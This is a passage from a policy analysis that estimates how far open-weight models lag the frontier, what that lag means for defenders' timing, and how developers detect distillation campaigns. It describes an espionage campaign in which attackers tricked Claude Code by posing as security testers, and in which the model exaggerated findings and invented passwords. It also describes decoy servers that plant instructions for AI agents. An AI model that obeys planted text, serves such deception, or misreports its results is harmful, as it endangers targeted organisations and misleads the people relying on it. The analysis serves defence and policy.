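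The lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones. This is probably because developers of open-weight models train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until its public scores improve. One speculation in the analysis is that this also happens to a lesser degree with private tests, so the lag on real work could be even longer.

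Other biases could make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of these benchmarks, which may have helped its closed models cross thresholds early. Closed models also get more test runs, so they have more chances to cross a threshold by luck. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so someone had to judge which data points to keep. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and human analysts overruled some. The difference between public and private tests is still credible, because government evaluators found the same pattern with their own tests.

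The measured lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for open-weight models on a benchmark that tests reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Tests that models have nearly mastered can hide a lag altogether. On a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%, although Opus 4.8 was clearly better at hacking and programming.

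Unreleased models bias the estimate in the other direction. Epoch AI notes that closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models and that its index includes only models with enough public results, so its estimate may understate the true gap. Suppose a developer's model reaches a dangerous level in January, the developer releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. Outsiders will measure a lag of four months, but the actual lag is seven. The developer should therefore keep a private version of the closed-model trend line that includes its own unreleased models.

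### Government tests of Chinese models

General indexes can miss the skill that a developer cares about most. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of the lag in hacking alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

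AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with difficulty levels from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro.

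The other was a group of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The one AISI describes in detail, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, which the headline range doesn't reflect.

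AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even though it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A developer worried about biological weapons, for example, would need a separate estimate.

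The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models across several fields. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. It combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

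p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

In DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the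 ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) puts the model's overall capabilities at the level of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its hacking capabilities at the level of Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The table shows how much the lag of the same two models varies by test.

| Source of the comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
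| The model's own developer | About 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index | Not in the calculation | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | No estimate | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | 8 months | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |

Developers' own figures give the shortest lags, and private tests and long tasks give the longest. This is roughly the order one would expect if training to the test and task length explain most of the differences. AISI and CAISI closely agreed on GLM-5.2's hacking skill, which is reassuring because they used different tasks.

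UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the best closed models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the model's uneven strengths.

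Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. It has matched the frontier on this test if a match means succeeding at least once, but it is far less reliable than the best closed models, which succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten. Attackers can often try again, and with a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network has no active defenders, and in a real one repeated failures might set off an alarm. A developer should choose its definition of a match with the attacker's situation in mind, before it sees the scores.

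Analysts also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, while *How far behind are open models* found that it has grown since the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

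Part of the conflict comes from comparing different skills. In addition, the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched in AISI's tests all came out by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Kimi K3 had not caught up on ExploitBench three months later. It scored 32% in July, compared with about 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier tests. A developer that expects the lag to keep shrinking is relying on a trend that these jumps may already have interrupted.

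### Price and hardware

Open-weight lag shows when an ability becomes available, but not how many people can afford to use it. A developer can track affordability by measuring the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks over time. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark. Because the rate varies so much, a developer has to track the price of the specific skill it worries about.

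In recent AISI hacking tests, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28, a 45-fold reduction in five months. An attempt to hack a simulated network, using up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, and attackers who rent their own computers may pay more or less.

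The lowest price per attempt can be misleading, because the DeepSeek model got less far into the network. Cost per success is a better measure. Suppose a closed model costs $85 per attempt and succeeds seven times in ten, while an open-weight model costs $46 and succeeds once in ten. The open-weight model costs 46% less per attempt but $460 per success, compared with about $121 for the closed model. An attacker might still pay the higher price to avoid a service that can ban accounts.

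Token prices are also a poor measure of what a task costs. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. Input it had already processed cost $0.0145 per million tokens, about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's price. A model carrying out a long attack repeatedly rereads its earlier work, so the price of already processed input can matter more. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's earlier models had cost more and performed worse than American ones.

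Hardware determines who can run a model privately. The main limit is usually memory, and the amount a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in July 2025, has 235 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 235 gigabytes, which takes at least two of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes each. Halving the precision halves the memory but can make the model perform worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter on rented data-centre chips, including H200s, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

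A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily rent such chips, while a hobbyist is more likely to own a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI separately estimated that the best models able to run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A developer could track both lags, using the one for rented chips to assess the threat of attacks by organised groups and the one for gaming cards to assess misuse by individuals whose activity no cloud company can see.

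For either group, distance from the frontier may matter less than whether a model is good enough for a particular job. One programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes prefers a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model because it makes him supervise the code more closely. Similarly, a criminal who needs only convincing phishing emails has no reason to wait for the best model. The fixed score in the lag calculation should therefore represent the ability needed for a specific harm.

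### Observed misuse

Actual misuse is the most direct evidence that a dangerous ability has spread, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. AI companies began publishing regular reports on misuse in 2024 and 2025. Their numbers are hard to combine because each company counts something different. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries using its Gemini models. Anthropic has mostly described selected cases, such as a criminal who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A change in any of these numbers can also reflect the company's growth or better detection.

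The best-known case is an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company doing legitimate tests, then had Claude Code look for weaknesses, write attack code, collect passwords and sort stolen data. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

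The GTG-1002 campaign showed that closed models were useful for espionage by September 2025. It isn't evidence of diffusion, because the group used Anthropic's own service, which let Anthropic detect and stop the attack. But developers can use the ability demonstrated in the campaign as a baseline for measuring diffusion. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 even on AISI's harder hacking tests. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two months after detecting the campaign. So about nine months after the campaign, a group with similar skills could probably have used GLM-5.2 to run a comparable operation on its own computers, without any AI company seeing it.

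An attack that uses an open-weight model is a more informative signal of diffusion than another banned account. In November 2025, Google reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had attacked Ukraine with malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. Google could analyse the malware, but nobody has a central record of how people use downloaded models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy, and that much of this legitimate use is also hard to track.

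Decoy servers can provide some of the missing evidence, because they record attacks regardless of which model the attacker uses. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet and hid instructions to AI models in the text they display. An AI agent may follow these instructions, which a person or a simple script will usually ignore. Palisade then looks at response times, because an AI agent answers an unexpected question much faster than a person can type. In roughly the first three months, the servers recorded about 8 million attempted attacks, of which eight appeared to come from AI agents.

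A rate of one in a million suggests that autonomous AI attacks on random servers were rare at the time. But the method only catches agents that obey planted instructions, and newer models are harder to trick. CAISI tried publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The number of agents detected by decoy servers could therefore fall while the number of AI attackers rises. To correct for this, Palisade or a developer could regularly test the decoys with current open-weight models and record what share of them the decoys catch. If they catch half, eight detections would suggest about 16 agents.

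### Calculating when to start

The lag matters because it limits how long defenders have to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. If L is the lag and D is the time a defence takes, the latest safe starting date, counted from the day the frontier model reaches the dangerous level, is:

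latest start = L − D

If open-weight models follow in four months and the defence takes six, the answer is minus two months, so work has to begin two months before the frontier model reaches the level. The table gives the results for other values.

| Open-weight lag | Defence takes 3 months | Defence takes 6 months | Defence takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month after | 2 months before | 5 months before |
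| 6 months | 3 months after | The same day | 3 months before |
| 8 months | 5 months after | 2 months after | 1 month before |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags the frontier by four months, while CAISI estimates eight. A developer using Epoch AI's estimate would have to start preparing a defence four months earlier than one using CAISI's. If the defence takes six months to prepare, CAISI's estimate would let the developer wait until its own model has reached the capability level, while Epoch AI's would require it to start before then, based on a forecast.

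The developer can make such a forecast from tests of its own models. It can set an alarm score by working back from the dangerous level, as it does for open-weight scores. If its own best score is rising by 4 points a month towards a dangerous level of 80, an alarm at 72 gives two months' notice, and one at 68 leaves an extra month to confirm the result and agree on a response. Most safety frameworks use such tests to decide on safeguards for the developer's own model, and the developer can also use them to decide when to start preparing everyone else.

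Planning around the average lag leaves too little margin. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be three, four, five, six or seven months. The average is five, so a developer whose defence takes six months to prepare might start one month before its own model reaches the capability level and finish in month five. Open-weight models would arrive before then in two cases out of five. Starting two months early reduces this to one case in five, and starting three months early removes the risk in this example. But starting early risks unnecessary work, because the developer's model may never reach that level.

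The developer can also gain time by delaying its model's release. In the earlier example, the model reached the dangerous level in January and was released in April, and an open-weight model matched it in August. A six-month defence that begins in January will be ready in July, provided the developer recognises the level straight away and gives defenders access to the unreleased model. A defence that begins at the April release won't be ready until October, two months after the open-weight model reaches the dangerous level.

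If followers rely on the released model, for instance by training on its answers, delaying the release further, until June, might mean they match it in October instead of August. If they are making the same advances through their own research, they will still match it in August, and the delay will help only if defenders use the model in the meantime.

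## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its own service

Delaying a release slows a follower only if the follower trains on the released model's answers. A developer can partly tell which rivals do this from its usage data, because anyone collecting a model's answers in bulk has to send it the questions.

An extraction campaign is large-scale, unauthorised querying of a model to gather training data for another. Besides eroding the developer's lead, it may harm the public. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that the second model may learn skills useful for cyberattacks from harmless coding answers, without the safeguards that limit the original.

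The questions a rival asks in a copying campaign also show which skills it wants its own model to learn. This is more specific than the evidence from a large chip purchase, which shows only that a company is going to train something. The questions give early warning, because a company has to collect training data before training on it.

### What the questions show

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running extraction campaigns against its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its rule against commercial access from China.

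| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the questions targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

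MiniMax generated almost four-fifths of the traffic and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task instead of answering a single question. A developer that saw this traffic could expect MiniMax's next model to improve most at programming.

Small campaigns can be informative too. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the approaches that score well. In other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about subjects such as Chinese dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

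### Telling a campaign from ordinary use

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. An office worker preparing a sales report might send the same prompt. The prompt became suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

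A developer that checks accounts one at a time can easily miss a copying campaign. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each. Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that this campaign made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which a busy programmer could exceed in a morning. Some accounts were much more active than average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

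Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts. The signs it lists are a very large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. It has built classifiers, programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and other tools that find accounts acting together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods.

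A developer can measure concentration by sorting a group's requests by skill, squaring each skill's share of the total and adding up the squares. A group that divides its requests equally among ten skills scores 0.1, while one that sends 90% of them to coding and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine scores about 0.81. A software company would also score high, so the developer should compare each group with known customers in the same trade. Anthropic's February post doesn't give a formula, a threshold or an error rate for its own detectors.

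An alarm for concentrated questions will also miss some campaigns. DeepSeek's reasoning questions covered diverse tasks, so an alarm for unusually wide-ranging questions would work better against that campaign, although it could miss MiniMax's.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published further indicators in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and personal subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists others from the same advisory, including round-the-clock use without idle periods and sudden changes in an account's identifying details.

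None of these indicators can reliably show that a single account belongs to a campaign, because campaign accounts are so rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a campaign, and a detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the others. It will flag 900 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to the campaign.

Now suppose the developer looks only for groups of about 100 flagged accounts that share payment details. The campaign's accounts form nine such groups. Most of the wrongly flagged accounts have nothing in common, but the accounts of three large customers form one group each. Nine of the 12 groups, or 75%, therefore belong to the campaign. The developer can investigate 12 groups by hand, but could not investigate almost 11,000 accounts that way.

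### Finding out who is behind the traffic

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request). It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

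For some campaigns, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors behaving the same way on their own platforms. Their records come from different users and systems, so this is close to independent evidence. (Anthropic also passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.)

Tracing accounts to a rival's employees doesn't prove that the company planned the copying, because a few researchers might be running an experiment without their managers' knowledge. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, guesses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's campaign involved a small team and that much of the company's training staff didn't know about it. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to explain this way. A developer should therefore record separate probabilities that the accounts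 belong to a rival's staff and that the rival is training a major model on the answers.

### The MiniMax campaign

The MiniMax case is the best public example of early warning from an extraction campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so could follow the process from data collection to launch. Anthropic attributed the traffic through metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap.

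Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed of the switch suggests that MiniMax was following Claude releases closely, had a system that could easily change models, and wanted the newest abilities enough to interrupt work in progress. The rest of the traffic stayed where it was, perhaps because MiniMax was finishing a dataset it had already planned.

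A 24-hour response means that a follower of this kind starts copying almost as soon as a model launches, which matters to a developer deciding when to release. The rest of the lag comes from collecting enough answers, training on them and testing the result. The switch also shows that the developer's own launches can change the signal.

Outsiders can't calculate the lead time, the most useful number in this case, because Anthropic didn't name MiniMax's model or say when it first noticed the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used answers from Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model in late 2025, but this may not be the same campaign. A developer could collect its own data by recording when each campaign starts, what it targets and when the suspected rival next releases a model. After five or six cases, it would have a rough estimate of the usual interval between the start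 of a campaign and a release, and would know how often no release follows.

A developer that detects a live campaign must decide how soon to ban the accounts. A ban limits the harm but also stops the developer from seeing what the rival is collecting. Watching for another month might reveal a change of target, but the rival would collect several million more answers. If the answers could help somebody build a weapon, the developer should stop the campaign immediately. If they only cover ordinary coding questions, a few more days of observation may be worth letting the rival collect more, particularly if the developer hasn't yet worked out who is responsible.

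An earlier case shows that a developer's service can yield evidence of copying without that evidence leading to an early warning. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that alarmed Washington, in January 2025. OpenAI began raising its concerns privately only after that release, according to Taipei Times (2026). The researchers apparently saw the activity early enough for a warning, but R1 still surprised most American policymakers.

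### Other accusations and what outsiders can check

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories 11 days before Anthropic made its own accusation, in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China. A Reuters report carried by The News quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. In the same month, Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries against its Gemini models, as Lawfare notes.

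In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so later versions could have used some of these answers, but the dates can't all be right. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself released as an open-weight model.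 These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to check each claim separately.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. If the claim is correct, Moonshot must have collected and used the data within weeks, probably in the last stage of training.

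SCSP published the largest total in October 2026, at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. That total adds 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba to the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February. SCSP's separate figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million because Anthropic had rounded its February total down. SCSP says that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts, so its report is not a second source for Anthropic's numbers.

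| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges | Nothing directly, because Anthropic holds the records |
| Anthropic: metadata matched Moonshot's senior staff | The staff profiles, but not the metadata |
| Anthropic: the timing fitted MiniMax's roadmap | The roadmap and release dates, but not the dates of the traffic |
| NSA, CISA and FBI: DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the listed models | Release dates, which rule out some combinations |
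| SCSP: 44.8 million exchanges in total | The addition, but not the numbers that went into it |

Testing the finished models doesn't settle whether copying took place, either. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later report, based on anonymous sources, that both companies had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra's answers. The article cautions that similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's model. Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same websites, which now contain a lot of AI-written text.

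An independent auditor could resolve much of this. Anthropic or OpenAI could let a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute inspect a random sample of flagged accounts in confidence and publish how many it agrees were correctly flagged. This would at least give an error rate for the detection, even if some of the evidence for attribution had to remain secret.

### How much the answers help a rival

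Lambert made a rough calculation soon after Anthropic's disclosure. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For the 16.4 million exchanges from Moonshot and MiniMax, that gives:

16.4 million × 10,000 ≈ 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 ≈ 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to 150–400 billion tokens, which he considers enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

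The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic hasn't published. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, the same traffic would contain about 16 billion tokens, fewer than Olmo 3's set. The number of exchanges also doesn't cover everything DeepSeek obtained, since, according to the September advisory, it used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI too.

Lambert points out that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. Copying is also limited because the best models now need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Those attempts take up most of the computing power, and a rival can't replace them with Claude's answers. It could still speed up reinforcement learning by using Claude to write tasks for its model and grade the results. Anthropic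 reports seeing requests for both.

In an internal experiment, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the stronger model's exact internal reasoning, while the other's included only the summaries and answers that normal users see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels.

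OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning may limit the spread of hacking skills. But both student models learned from the stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with one trained without it. A developer needs that comparison to estimate how much an extraction campaign shortens a rival's work.

Rivals may also be able to train on the outputs of other models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good enough for this purpose, which weakens the argument that open-weight developers depend on Claude or GPT. According to the blog Interconnected, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for some Chinese laboratories. It would hurt small independent companies most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

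In April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House science adviser Michael Kratsios' argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at stopping extraction. If he is right, models that rely on copying should fall behind once developers block it.

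SCSP's chart of scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't help much in deciding between these views. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. Extraction was supposedly under way throughout 2025, while the gap widened. The gap might have widened more without the copied data, or the data might have made little difference. SCSP itself says that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering progress from the effects of distillation.

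On this evidence, the "critical core" claim goes too far. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much of a finished model's ability came from the answers. Lambert's middle position, that the data can help a lot with particular skills but is probably not decisive overall, fits the published figures better. Developers' attempts to stop extraction may provide a more direct test, since Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a later fall of around 90 to 99% in the data taken.

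A copying campaign can be a useful warning even if the data barely helps the company collecting it. MiniMax's questions would have revealed its interest in coding agents even if the answers had been worthless for training. How much the data helps matters much more when a developer is deciding whether to delay a release or restrict access to slow a rival down.

### Motives and double standards

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the companies it accused, and it used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China that it already supported. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) describes a sceptical public reaction. Critics pointed out that authors had accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models, a case it settled for $1.5 billion in 2025.

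Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that he doesn't see distillation itself as a serious commercial threat to the company, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, 2026). He worries more that another model might inherit dangerous abilities without the corresponding restrictions. This concern is plausible, but it also supports the policies Anthropic was already asking for, so his statement still needs an independent check.

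China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the day after the September advisory, calling them baseless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had openly disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* provides a translation. The Associated Press asked DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai for comment, but none responded immediately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

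The ministry is right that American companies do this too. The investment firm Sequoia Capital writes that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output for training (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Moonshot, however, publishes its model and allows such use, whereas Anthropic's complaint concerns false accounts and broken terms of service. Musk's admission is a closer parallel, and it suggests that developers should watch for extraction by domestic rivals as well.

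### The cost to legitimate users

Plenty of legitimate work looks like extraction. A university testing Claude on programming problems will send thousands of almost identical prompts about one narrow skill, perhaps all night. A company might use a model to clean up a million customer records. Lambert says most distillation is rather benign and consists largely of using a model to process and refine existing data. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its answers to build competing models, so two customers can send the same requests and only one may be breaking the rules, depending on how they use the answers.

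Even a confirmed rival may use a model for ordinary work. According to the September advisory, MiniMax's staff used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop the company's own software. Such work would also involve agentic coding, so it is hard to distinguish from the collection of training data on that subject. Any count of a rival's exchanges may therefore include some everyday programming.

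Detection also reduces users' privacy. A developer has to analyse what people write to compare prompts, and may match an account to a named person when attributing activity. The same methods could expose a journalist or government critic who has good reason to hide their identity. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks, and Anthropic has already tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Much of the burden of these checks falls on honest students and small companies.

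A developer can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by having software first compare accounts' timing, payment details and prompt structure. Staff would read prompts only from groups of accounts that passed a threshold, and the developer would delete the comparison data for all other accounts after a fixed period. This protects most users, although it may miss small campaigns like DeepSeek's.

According to Help Net Security, the advisory suggests that developers send suspected operators to weaker models without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then get a worse model than they paid for and not know to appeal. If that customer were a university testing the best closed models, it would publish scores that were too low, and the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones would look shorter than it is.

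## Tracking competitors' models and safeguards

An extraction campaign shows what one kind of rival is collecting, but rivals that rely on their own research leave no such trace. Even a well-documented campaign reveals nothing about the safeguards on the finished model. Developers now need to know about those safeguards too, because several have adopted rules for their own conduct that depend partly on what rivals do.

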